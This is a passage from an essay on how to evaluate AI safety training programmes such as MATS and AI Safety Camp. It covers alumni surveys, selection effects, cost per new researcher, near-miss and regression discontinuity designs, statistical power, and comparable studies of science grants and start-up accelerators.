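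Respondents could also tick more than one box on the form. One, who had organised two conferences, reported that probably no version would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The answers may refer to different conferences, since they can't all be true of the same one. The difference matters to a funder because bringing a long-lived result forward by a few months is worth far less than producing one that would never have existed.

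Written answers can be easier to assess than ticked boxes. Jesse Hoogland told MATS that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that his group had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Another researcher in his subfield could dispute that estimate by pointing to who else was working on the idea at the time, which nobody could do with a ticked box marked "possibly". However, the estimate covers Timaeus's effect on the agenda, and MATS can claim credit only for the part of that speed-up that came from its help to Timaeus.

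Alumni could also report harm. One thought that he would have become a better engineer by staying in his old job. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70 per cent sure that the change was good. A third left feeling out of place in the field and became less involved. MATS deserves credit for publishing these answers, which few programmes would volunteer. But people who had a bad time are presumably less likely to fill in the programme's survey, so it may have missed some of them.

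### The people who did not reply, and the people who got in

An audit of 17 talent programmes found only one besides MATS that published a response rate. Readers can use the rate to work out how much the missing replies could matter. Of the MATS alumni who responded, 78 per cent (56 people) were working on alignment or control. About 85 did not reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of them worked in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in the field, the share was 57 per cent.

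Career records can narrow this range without anyone's cooperation. MATS said it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Such a search can supply the jobs and publications of alumni who didn't respond, but not what they would have said about MATS.

With so few respondents, small choices about whom to include change the results a lot. MATS first reported that 7 per cent of respondents were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), and later corrected this to 1.4 per cent. The original figure represented five people. Two had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered, and two had replied too late to be counted, which left one. Including the two late replies would give 4.1 per cent, but MATS considered this misleading because it had left out other late replies.

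The job descriptions also show how hard it is to sort careers into good and bad outcomes. Of the three eligible alumni who chose the capabilities category, two described work on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and one of them also described work on alignment. According to MATS, the third was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Someone compiling a careers database could count any of the three as a good or a bad outcome.

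Even if everyone replied, the results would still reflect a selection effect, a difference that comes from who got in rather than from what the programme did for them. MATS accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, by its own estimate in the comment on the Camp's assessment. Competition has since increased, with about 2,200 people applying for some 120 places in 2026. MATS advises applicants to take an introductory course in AI safety first, and it describes many of those it rejects as very proficient researchers or engineers. People chosen this way would do well at most things, and many of them had decided to work on AI safety before they applied.

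In the summer of 2023, MATS paid participants $4,800 a month, and 30 per cent of survey respondents said they would have attended without pay. People that determined would probably have looked for another way into the field, which suggests that the programme is credited with careers that it identified through admissions but did not cause.

The 30 per cent figure can also be read more favourably. Someone willing to give up $4,800 a month must think the rest of the programme is worth a lot, and 72 per cent of respondents to MATS rated mentorship as at least a significant part of the value they got. If the mentors were not available anywhere else, a determined person might still have needed MATS to do good research. Both readings can hold for the same alumnus, who might have entered the field without the programme, but later and with a worse mentor. The figure therefore weakens the claim that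 MATS brings in people who would otherwise be lost to the field, but has much less bearing on the claim that it speeds people up.

### Later surveys

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, 106 of which it could assign to one of its more recent cohorts. MATS warns that the replies come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

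The warning is justified, and the analysis's conclusions also contradict its table. According to the conclusions, between 50 and a little over 80 per cent of respondents work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort. No cohort in the table is below 83 per cent, and the overall share is about 95 per cent. Most respondents also count as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so the two categories must overlap. The conclusions also state that alumni credit MATS mainly with professional connections and a stronger CV, and less often with skills. In the table, skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by the CV with 30 and connections with 24. A funder who read only the conclusions would think that the programme worked mostly as a credential.

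The table does show why the timing of a survey matters. In the second cohort of the programme's seventh round, 75 per cent of respondents had published something since MATS, compared with 40 and 33 per cent in the two cohorts of the eighth round. This is much more likely to be because the newer alumni had not had time to publish than because they are weaker researchers. Two equally good programmes will report different success rates if one surveys people six months after they leave and the other waits two years.

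The 2025 breakdown covers jobs, funding and publications but not whether any of them would have happened anyway, so it does not update the 78 per cent figure. MATS has said it is preparing a new impact analysis.

ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, published an impact assessment in 2026 that it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to alumni who did not answer, and a full cost per outcome. It chose its outcome measures before it sent out the survey, though not before the bootcamps took place, so it could not pick whichever measure looked best afterwards. It has no comparison group yet but aims to have one for its next cohort. Until then, its extrapolation can correct for alumni who were too busy or too disappointed to reply, but it can't separate the bootcamp's effect from what participants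 would have done anyway.

### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers took the less common step of commissioning an outside assessment, paying $10,000 for it from separate funding. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, published the result in January 2024. Yagudin and Gavin Leech, both directors of Arb, had attended the Camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but Arb invited the two directors and two of the Camp's organisers to comment before publication.

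The assessment discloses these conflicts at the top but is less explicit about another. It presents Leech, a co-founder of the firm doing the assessment, as a typical example of the survey respondents who said that the Camp was pivotal to their move into AI safety. The survey had only 24 respondents, and the text puts the number who said this at four in one place and five in another. If Leech is one of the four, leaving him out lowers the share from 17 to 13 per cent.

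Holton and Yagudin chose to count new researchers, meaning people who would not otherwise have joined the field. They used a simple model in which a field's productivity is the number of researchers multiplied by how hard they work, how good they are, and how well they are matched to projects. They argued that only the number can grow without limit, and that a short programme is unlikely to have a lasting effect on the other three factors. The second argument is stronger than the first. A 10 per cent gain in any factor raises productivity by 10 per cent, so a ceiling on skill in the very long run has little bearing on whether a programme should try to improve it this year.

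To count new researchers, the assessors looked up 101 participants from the Camp's fourth, fifth and sixth editions. These editions were old enough for later careers to be visible, and all three took place online, which reduced the variation between them. The assessors searched for people who had published nothing on AI safety before the Camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the Camp project or work that followed from it. They found 21 (20.8 per cent). They then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because such people were probably already on their way into AI safety. This left 8 (7.9 per cent) whose careers had plausibly changed direction, including Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research.

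The filter can wrongly exclude people as well as wrongly include them. It would exclude an experienced machine learning researcher who switched to safety because of the Camp, but include a student who had long planned a career in safety and had no research experience yet. Publications "relating to AI/AIS" (AI or AI safety) also qualified, so a new author didn't have to be working on safety. Many participants were at the age when researchers publish their first papers, so some of the 21 would have qualified even without the Camp.

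The survey figures were higher. Four of the 24 respondents said the Camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Because only about a tenth of participants responded, and people with strong feelings are more likely to reply, Holton and Yagudin also calculated a conservative rate of 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent, which assumes that the Camp converted none of the non-respondents.

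That figure removes the effect of non-response but still depends on the four people's own accounts being correct. If two of them would have entered the field anyway, the rate is 0.8 per cent. The career records suggest a higher rate. If the assessors were right about the eight people they found, and no one changed direction at any other edition of the Camp, the rate would be 8 out of 249, or 3.2 per cent, twice the conservative figure.

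Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence, because they trusted the career records more than the survey. The range is reasonable for such a small sample. If the 101 people are treated as a random sample, 8 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent, and possible errors in the judgements add further uncertainty. Holton said the result surprised him because he had expected nearly all participants to be heading for AI safety anyway, but found several clear cases of people who were not.

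### The cost of a new researcher

The Camp's organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants a year and divided the budget by the number of new researchers. Their four estimates, in the top two rows of the table, range from $6,000 to $60,000, and their summary gives the middle two, $12,000 and $30,000. The lower rows are calculated by applying the same method to the less favourable conversion rates.

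| Participants who become new researchers | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 | top of the assessors' range |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 | bottom of their range |
| 3.2% | $18,750 | $93,750 | 8 tracked participants out of 249 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 | 4 survey respondents out of 249 |

The highest figure is about thirty times the lowest. The budget accounts for a factor of five and the conversion rate for a factor of six. The organisers will eventually know the exact budget, but they may never know the conversion rate.

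Holton and Yagudin compared the Camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers and paid an average of $53,000 a year to people building up their skills. At that price, a $60,000 Camp does better than the grants if it converts more than 1.1 per cent of its participants, which it does even on the conservative estimate. A $300,000 Camp has to convert 5.7 per cent, which is near the bottom of the assessors' range. These thresholds assume that every grant produces a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, an assumption the assessors called optimistic. If only half of the grants did, the more expensive Camp would need to convert 2.8 per cent.

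So the case for the cheap version of the Camp is fairly strong despite the uncertainty about its conversion rate, while the case for the expensive version depends on that rate. This conclusion is more useful to a donor than any single estimate of the cost per researcher. But it assumes that the past rate will hold as the Camp grows, and the Camp grew from 32 ordinary participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth. A programme that expands fourfold may have to admit people who are less likely to become researchers, or it may just reach more suitable people.

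The budget also leaves out the participants' own time. If 100 people each give ten hours a week for twelve weeks, they contribute 12,000 hours, worth $240,000 at $20 an hour. The hours and the wage are invented, but the total would be of this order for any part-time programme of that size. A donor who cares only about how much her own money achieves can ignore this, but it matters to whether the Camp is a good use of the field's resources, because some participants would otherwise have spent those evenings on other research.

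Holton and Yagudin then asked whether creating a new researcher for roughly $40,000 was better than paying an existing one about $80,000 for a year. They argued that if a university or company later employs the new researcher, the original funder gets all of the later work free. But the employer might otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, in which case the field gains much less than a whole career, even though the funder pays nothing more. If the same funder keeps paying the new researcher, the benefit depends on how much better her projects are than those the money would otherwise have funded. Holton guessed that new researchers were worth more to the field than additional money for established ones, but said the answer would change if the field was short of funding rather than people.

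### Objections and replies

Critics in the comments questioned whether the Camp's editions should be assessed together. One wrote that they probably should not, because the format, leadership and participants had changed so much from year to year. Holton replied that he trusted the career records more for this reason, since they came from three online editions with a similar format, and suggested repeating the exercise on the much larger eighth edition. His reply answers the objection for the 7.9 per cent figure but not for the survey figures, which cover every edition.

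It also limits how far the 7.9 per cent applies to a Camp held in person. An alumnus of an early edition thought the main benefit to him was encouragement to take himself seriously as a researcher, and imagined that this worked twenty times better face to face. His figure of twenty is not evidence, but if he is even partly right, a rate measured online would be too low for the early camps.

People argued less about the use of publications as a measure of success, because Holton and Yagudin had already called it flawed. They did not try to judge the quality of the research, which they considered too difficult, and some good outcomes don't produce a publication. For example, Michael Pokorny was a software engineer at Google who later joined the Superalignment team at OpenAI, although the assessors thought the Camp had played only a small part in his career. A headcount also gives every researcher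 the same weight. If one of the eight turns out to matter more than the other seven together, the average cost per researcher is a poor guide to the Camp's value, which then depends mostly on whether the Camp was responsible for that one person.

MATS objected that the assessment left out people who learned to lead research projects at the Camp. Several people had told MATS that the Camp helped them do this, and MATS thinks the field's growth is limited mainly by a shortage of good research leads. Holton replied that, to be conservative, he had treated any effect he could not measure as negligible. But the assessment also assumes that the Camp did no harm to its participants or the field. That raises the estimate, and the two assumptions may not cancel out.

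MATS also disputed the comparison with an established researcher's salary, arguing that good independent researchers have to be trained before anyone can fund them. Holton and Yagudin had noted that programmes for different career stages complement each other, and Holton agreed that costs per researcher at the Camp and at MATS were not cleanly comparable.

One commenter's career shows the difficulty. He got his start in alignment at the Camp, where his mentors introduced him to the online research community EleutherAI. This led him to an introductory course, after which he attended MATS twice and did about a year of independent research on grants. The Camp, the course, MATS and the grantmaker could each count him when calculating their cost per researcher.

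MATS recommended avoiding the problem by judging each programme on how well it moved people through its own stage of the pipeline. One of the Camp's organisers rejected the idea of a pipeline. She replied that participants arrive at very different points in their careers, and that one of the previous year's research leads had returned as a participant in another project, which she saw as lending expertise rather than a step backwards. She wanted Arb to ask people who had attended several programmes how much each had mattered. Their answers would be evidence like Hobbhahn's about Apollo, which is valuable when it is as specific as his, but the evaluator would still have to convert it into shares of credit.

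Holton and Yagudin themselves raised the hardest objection. The Camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seem to change direction after it may not have needed it. They answered with the filter that reduced 21 people to 8, and with respondents who said outright that the Camp was decisive. Both help, but neither solves the central problem, because the filter uses research experience as a stand-in for intentions, and the respondents are recalling their intentions years later. The Camp could get better evidence by asking on its application form what applicants would do if it turned them down, which would record their plans before the programme could change them.

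### What alumni know, and what their records can settle

People who have been through a programme know some things that no outsider can find out, such as whether they had heard of alignment research before, whether they had another offer, and whether they were about to give up. Their accounts are unreliable on anything that depended on other people. A researcher who says she would never have got her job without MATS can't know whom the employer would have hired instead, or whether her mentor would have taken her on through some other route.

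Alumni are more believable when they say a programme didn't help them than when they say it did, because gratitude can bias them towards giving it credit. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni about their progress through job applications, and 8 per cent of those asked said the programme had contributed nothing to it. The true share is probably higher, because people who got nothing from a programme have less reason to answer its survey.

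Career records are most useful for setting an upper limit on how many careers a programme launched. If 21 of 101 participants began publishing after the Camp, then at most 21 of them can owe their start as published researchers to it, even if more say they do. Anyone can check a larger claim by searching for the participants' publications. The records can't set a lower limit, because all 21 might have started publishing without the Camp. To find out how many would have, an evaluator needs to know what happened to similar people who did not attend, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.

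Even a rough comparison group can greatly reduce a programme's apparent effect. Impact Academy ran Future Academy, a fellowship outside AI safety for people who wanted careers that do a lot of good, and asked both its fellows and a control group about their careers. Among the fellows, 92 per cent said they had changed their plans in ways they thought would give them more impact, compared with 71 per cent of the control group. The difference is 21 percentage points, less than a quarter of the fellows' figure, and it reflects the programme's effect only if the two groups were alike to begin with.

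## Comparing people who were admitted with people who were not

Rejected applicants can show how people similar to a programme's participants fare without it. They wanted the same training at the same time, and the programme already has their names and often their scores. Most are a poor match because the selectors judged them less suitable than the people admitted. The closest matches are near-miss applicants, whose scores fell just below the admission threshold.

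Even applicants who narrowly missed admission don't show what would have happened without the programme, because being rejected can affect what they do next. Some may get discouraged and leave the field, which makes the programme look better than it is. Others may get into a rival programme, and the comparison then measures the programme's benefit over its rivals rather than over no training. A funder deciding whether to renew one organisation's grant may want to know its benefit over rivals.

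### Three designs

In a simple near-miss comparison, an evaluator compares, for example, the 50 applicants who only just got in with the 50 who only just missed. She chooses an outcome, such as having a full-time job in AI safety 18 months after the decision. If 60 per cent of the admitted group and 45 per cent of the rejected group have such jobs, she estimates the programme's effect at 15 percentage points. The admitted group still scored slightly higher, so some of the 15 points may reflect ability rather than the programme. She can check whether the groups had similar records when they applied, but not whether they were equally determined.

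Regression discontinuity uses the scores themselves to remove this bias. The evaluator plots the outcome against the score and fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones. Both lines usually slope upwards, because stronger applicants do better with or without the programme. She extends each line to the threshold *c* and measures the gap between them:

**Effect at the threshold = (expected outcome just above c) − (expected outcome just below c)**

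Suppose rejected applicants who scored 60 have a 40 per cent chance of getting a safety job, and the chance rises by one percentage point with each extra mark. At the admission threshold of 70, this trend gives a 50 per cent chance. If admitted applicants at the threshold have a 62 per cent chance, the effect of admission is 12 percentage points. The method doesn't count the 10-point rise between scores of 60 and 70 as part of the effect, because that rise reflects differences between applicants.

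Programmes don't always follow their own thresholds. If crossing the threshold raises the chance of admission only from 20 to 80 per cent, the evaluator divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in admission, so a 12-point jump in the outcome implies an effect of 12 / 0.6, or 20 points. Statisticians call this a fuzzy design. Whether or not the threshold is strictly followed, the comparison fails if selectors raise their favourites' scores from 69 to 70, because the applicants on either side then differ by more than chance. An unusual number of applicants just above the threshold is a sign of this.

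A lottery removes the need for a threshold. The programme sets aside the applicants it is certain it wants and those it is certain it doesn't, then draws lots among the qualified people in between. It later compares everyone in the draw who was offered a place with everyone who wasn't. People who turned down an offer stay in the first group, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. Because the draw is random, the two groups are alike on average in everything, including determination. The drawback is that the programme must hold the lottery before it starts and then wait for the results.

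### A proposal that uses old applications

None of the AI safety programmes in the audit of 17 has published any of these kinds of comparison. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, proposed a cheap one in 2026. Programmes already score their applicants and keep the scores, so they could run a regression discontinuity analysis on past rounds. Her main outcome is full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and her second is publications. An evaluator could look up both online. Most programmes are too small to study alone, so she would pool data from several.

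She argues that scores near a threshold are a poor guide to who is better. Her evidence includes a forum analysis of a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. On average the ratings hardly changed, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If ratings change that much, a half-point gap between two applicants is mostly noise.

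Over a wider range, application data do seem to be informative. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* is an unsigned analysis of MATS fellows, written to help design the programme's autumn 2026 round. It measures prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a fellow who went on to publish above one who didn't, where 0.5 is chance. In four cohorts of between 21 and 87 fellows, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.78. These values are probably too high, because the analysis tested each model on the same fellows it was fitted to. They are also imprecise, with confidence intervals reaching as low as 0.54 and as high as 0.97. In the two most recent of these cohorts, the strongest predictor was a score for the applicant's earlier publications. Some of the people MATS admits would evidently have published anyway, so comparing all its fellows with all its rejected applicants would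 overstate the programme's effect.

The same analysis uses a publication record with 584 entries for MATS alumni. MATS has therefore already collected half the data for a near-miss study, and would still need the same information about the people it narrowly rejected.

Consent is the main practical problem. Applicants supplied their details so that a programme could decide whether to admit them, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters thinks a programme should either ask past applicants for permission or document why it has a legitimate interest in the analysis, replace names with codes, and report nothing about individuals. Asking for permission could bring back the problem of response rates, because rejected applicants who have since done well may be more willing to agree. For future rounds, she recommends adding a consent checkbox to the application form, so that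 applicants choose before they know the result.

The search could also favour the programme. Staff hear about alumni's new jobs but not about those of rejected applicants, so if they fill gaps in LinkedIn data from memory, they will miss more successes among the people they rejected. A researcher can avoid this by looking up everyone in the same way, preferably without knowing who got in.

### How many people a study needs

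Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Evaluators usually aim for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If about half of each group would have a safety job anyway, the smallest difference that *n* people in each group can reliably reveal is roughly

**(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)**

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With 100 people in each group, the square root is 0.071 and the detectable difference is about 20 percentage points. A programme that raised its fellows' chances from 50 to 60 per cent would do a lot of good, but a study of this size would probably fail to detect the improvement. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people.

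Regression discontinuity needs even more people than a simple comparison of averages, because it compares the ends of two fitted lines, and a small error in a line's slope moves its end a long way. If scores are spread evenly and the evaluator fits a straight line on each side, the variance at the end of each line is four times the variance of the group's average, so the smallest difference the evaluator can detect doubles.

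| People in each group | Detectable difference, lottery or simple comparison | Detectable difference, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 28 points |
| 400 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 10 points |

ARENA, a programme that teaches engineering skills for alignment research, takes about 30 people per cohort, and LASR Labs, a research programme, takes 12 to 16, so neither could fill the first row for years. Pooling the programmes would help, but the result would describe an average programme, while a donor wants to know about the one asking for money. Pooling also complicates the comparison, because someone LASR narrowly rejected may be a fellow at MATS.

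For *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people who went to a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia, both before it and six months after, and compared them with people who had not gone. The 38 attendees and 40 others showed no clear difference in how their behaviour changed. However, a commenter calculated that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its scales, roughly equivalent to a fifth of respondents moving up one level, and that it needed about 200 people in each group. The two groups also differed before the conference, and 41 per cent of attendees did not complete the second survey. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the conference worked.

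An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a small study of AI safety programmes would end the same way, and that funders would read "no significant effect" as "no effect". Another commenter replied that a small study can still inform a decision if readers look at the range of plausible effects. With 100 people in each group and an observed difference of 10 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The programme may have had no effect, but if its fundraising implied that half its fellows owed their jobs to it, that claim would be very hard to defend after such a result.

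Crossing the threshold also has to make a large difference to an applicant's chance of admission. In MATS's summer 2026 round, language models screened the applications and scored those that passed. Roughly the top 600 applicants then competed for about 120 places, with each mentor's research stream ranking its own applicants. Someone just inside the top 600 perhaps had a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Even if MATS raised its fellows' chances of a safety job by 20 percentage points, applicants just above that cutoff would be only 2 points more likely to get one than those just below it. A study would need tens of thousands of applicants to detect that difference. The useful thresholds are in the mentors' lists, between the last person each stream accepted and the first it put on a waiting list.

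### Results from science funding and start-ups

Economists and sociologists have used these designs to study science grants, where the samples are larger. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning a standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggest that researchers who were turned down found money elsewhere. The NIH's postdoctoral fellowships are a closer parallel to AI safety training, because they pay for junior researchers to develop. Jacob and Lefgren's companion paper, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, also found about one extra publication in five years, an increase of 20 per cent for these younger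 researchers.

A grant can advance a career without improving the research. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied Dutch early-career grants of €250,000, which went strictly to the highest-scoring applicants. They ordered applicants by how many ranks they were from the funding threshold, a method that would also suit MATS's separate lists. Among applicants one or two places above the threshold, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of those one or two places below. The narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later funding over eight years, and 28 per cent of them were full professors 10 to 16 years after applying, compared with 19 per cent of the narrow losers. But publications and citations did not jump at the threshold.

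An AI safety fellowship could produce the same pattern. If it works partly as a credential, a near-miss study that measures jobs might find a large effect even if the fellows were no better at research than the people who missed out. That is a reason to give weight to Thomas-Walters's second outcome, publications.

In the Dutch study, only 40 per cent of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the narrow winners. On these figures, the difference in applications accounts for roughly a third to a half of the difference in later wins. Rejection may have discouraged some of the losers from applying. If so, part of the measured benefit to winners is harm to losers that would not have occurred without the original grant.

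*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. The groups were alike on 11 characteristics before the decision, and a check for bunching of scores at the threshold found no sign of manipulation. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. Among those who stayed, however, 16.1 per cent of the near-miss group's papers over the next five years were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers. Wang and his co-authors concluded that failure seemed to have made those who stayed stronger.

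A later replication suggests that it probably didn't. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. It found the same advantage for narrow losers, but only among people who had applied again. Across everyone near the threshold, winners and losers had about the same citation rates. The advantage probably appeared because losers tended to reapply only if their work was going well, while winners reapplied more freely. Wang and his co-authors had tried to correct for this by removing the weakest winners, but if the losers who reapply are mostly highly cited, there may not be enough equally cited winners to match them. An evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing only the MATS alumni and near-misses who work in AI safety, because near-misses who got that far without help are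 likely to be unusually good. The comparison has to include everyone who applied, wherever they ended up.

The replication also shows how much a crude comparison can overstate an effect. Among all applicants, 26 per cent of early winners later received more funding, compared with 15 per cent of losers. Close to the threshold, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Most of the 11-point gap came from existing differences between winners and losers rather than from the award itself. Even with 1,699 people near the threshold, the remaining difference was too small to establish beyond reasonable doubt. A British study from 2026, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that an early grant increased later research income but made no other overall difference to academic results, although women who won gained citations relative to women who didn't.

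Start-up accelerators are closer to AI safety programmes in format, since they take cohorts for a few months and offer money, contacts and advice. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied 3,258 applicants to Start-Up Chile, a government programme that admitted 616 of them. Every participant received about $40,000 and shared office space. About a fifth of each cohort also won a place in an entrepreneurship school, which provided monthly meetings with staff and industry experts, introductions and publicity. The money and office space alone had no detectable effect on fundraising, size or survival. Combined with the school, they increased the average new business's staff from 0.9 employees to 1.8 and the average capital it raised from $37,000 to $112,000.

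This is encouraging for programmes whose main offer is mentorship. But the evidence for the school rests on only 59 businesses that got in and 217 that competed and didn't, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board. The study's methods may be its most useful lesson for AI safety. The study collected results for all applicants from the web, so it didn't rely on rejected founders answering a survey. It also compared different packages of help, which showed which part of the programme mattered. MATS gives its fellows a stipend, computing resources, a cohort and a mentor, and a single comparison between fellows and near-misses couldn't show which of these they needed.

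### Whether AI safety programmes should do this

Thomas-Walters's proposal prompted a long argument with people who run programmes. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good pointed out that some programmes admit everyone who passes an absolute standard, whether that is 15 people or 25, rather than filling a fixed number of places. This doesn't weaken the method, because a standard set in advance gives an evaluator a clear threshold, provided that selectors don't make exceptions for candidates they like.

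The same commenter's more serious objection was that, in his experience, the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and people who only just get in rarely turn out to be among the best. A comparison at the threshold would therefore mostly leave out the people with the most impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to the people near the threshold.

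Suppose each of the top three would do 10 units of good in the field and each of the other twelve would do 2. If the programme raises the chance of entering the field by 5 points for the top three and by 20 for the rest, it adds 1.5 units through the top three and 4.8 through the rest. If it raises everyone's chances by 20 points, the top three account for 6 units and the rest still account for 4.8. A good mentor might also make the best people better at work they would have done anyway, which would increase their share of the gain. Nobody has measured how much a programme changes the careers of its strongest applicants. Thomas-Walters accepts that a threshold estimate is better for deciding whether to take 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether a programme should exist.

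A lottery over the whole shortlist would include some of the strongest applicants, but Ryan Kidd of MATS says that mentors would not accept one. Mentors are volunteers, good mentors are much scarcer than good fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. MATS can't make them take someone they didn't choose. Advocates of lotteries argue that rankings among good applicants are noisy anyway, and that a draw with published rules may be fairer than pretending to tell them apart. One advocate suggested giving applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying they had qualified.

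A compromise would be to ask each mentor to name two acceptable applicants for their last place and toss a coin between them. With about 100 mentors, that would produce 100 winners and 100 losers, enough to detect a 20-point effect. But MATS has only about 120 fellows, so many mentors have just one place, and the coin would decide between their first and second choices. Kidd's objection is therefore strong against a lottery at MATS. It doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't require any mentor to take a different fellow.

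Kidd also argues that there isn't time. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, so the findings of a lottery held now might come too late to be of much use. Even then, he doubts that the answer would change much, though he accepts that it might help to compare fellowships with academic grants or steer staff towards better work. Another commenter went further, saying that programmes should assume they work, pick a short-term measure of performance and spend the money on improving it.

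The argument about time is weak against a retrospective study, because the 18 months have already passed for anyone who applied by early 2025. Looking up 200 people at half an hour each would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's work. The suggestion to pick a measure and improve it has a worse problem, because if the measure is the share of graduates with safety jobs, the easiest way to raise it is to admit people who would have got those jobs anyway.

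Because MATS's main aim is acceleration, as Kidd stressed, the proposed study should use time to first role as its outcome, as Thomas-Walters suggested. Suppose fellows start their first safety job 6 months after the admissions decision and near-misses start theirs after 14. A check at 18 months would show both groups employed, and so no effect, even though the programme brought the fellows' careers forward by 8 months.

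Some critics wanted more rigour than she had proposed. One, who works in global health, distrusts retrospective studies because a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if it liked the result. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the outcome definitions and the method before anyone sees the data. Another commenter, who has managed technical hiring, warned that interviewers often use the same score to mean different things and that the meanings shift as the panel changes. Programmes can test this now by comparing the scores on applications that two people scored. If the scores differ widely, luck largely decided which applicants near the threshold were admitted, which helps a near-miss comparison but makes it harder to pool scores from different rounds.

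### Who would have taken the job instead

A programme can change who gets a job without changing how many people work in AI safety. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for the same 100 posts. Without the programme, each group would get 50. The programme gives its fellows an advantage, so they get 60 and the near-misses get 40. An evaluator would find a difference of 20 percentage points, even if a perfect lottery had decided who was admitted, but the number of people working in the field would be the same. The comparison counts ten posts twice, as gains for the fellows and as losses for the near-misses.

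To find out whether this is happening, an evaluator has to ask employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this person had not applied. They might have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty. Managers have some reason to think well of someone they have just chosen, so a shortlist ranked before the decision is better evidence than their later recollection. Records of how long posts stay vacant, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each would show where replacements are scarce.

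Some jobs have no runner-up. A commenter with a background in education pointed out that many AI safety jobs don't exist when a fellow begins training, so the employer may have created the job because the fellow was available. An evaluator could then ask the employer whether it would have created the job for someone else. Programmes also save employers from searching. If a laboratory interviews MATS fellows because it trusts MATS's judgement, the programme has done something useful even when the fellow would have found a job without it. An evaluator could ask the laboratory what it would have spent to find the same person.

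An evaluator can then combine the two kinds of evidence in one estimate. Suppose that 20 of a programme's 100 fellows hold safety jobs they would not otherwise have got. Managers report that a quarter of these posts would have stayed empty for a year and that the rest would have gone to someone nine-tenths as good. If those runners-up leave the field, the programme adds 6.5 researcher-years in the first year: 5 from the posts that would have been empty and 1.5 from the slightly better hires. If all the runners-up instead find safety work that is just as useful and would otherwise have gone undone, the total is 20. Employers can estimate how many posts would have stayed empty and how good the runners-up were, but an evaluator would have to follow the runners-up to learn what they did instead.

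## Tracing whether an organisation's research changed the field

A research result has no rejected applicants to serve as a comparison group, so an evaluator has to reconstruct its history. This means establishing what the result was, when it first appeared, who adopted it and whether anyone else reached it independently, then estimating how much later it would have appeared without the group that published it.

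The contribution's name should be specific, because a broad description lets almost anyone claim credit. Hundreds of papers "made AI models easier to understand", but only one was the first to show that a particular algorithm recovers known features from artificial data. The contribution's date should be that of the first public version, which in AI safety is often a forum post published months before the formal paper.

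### Citations, adoption and testimony

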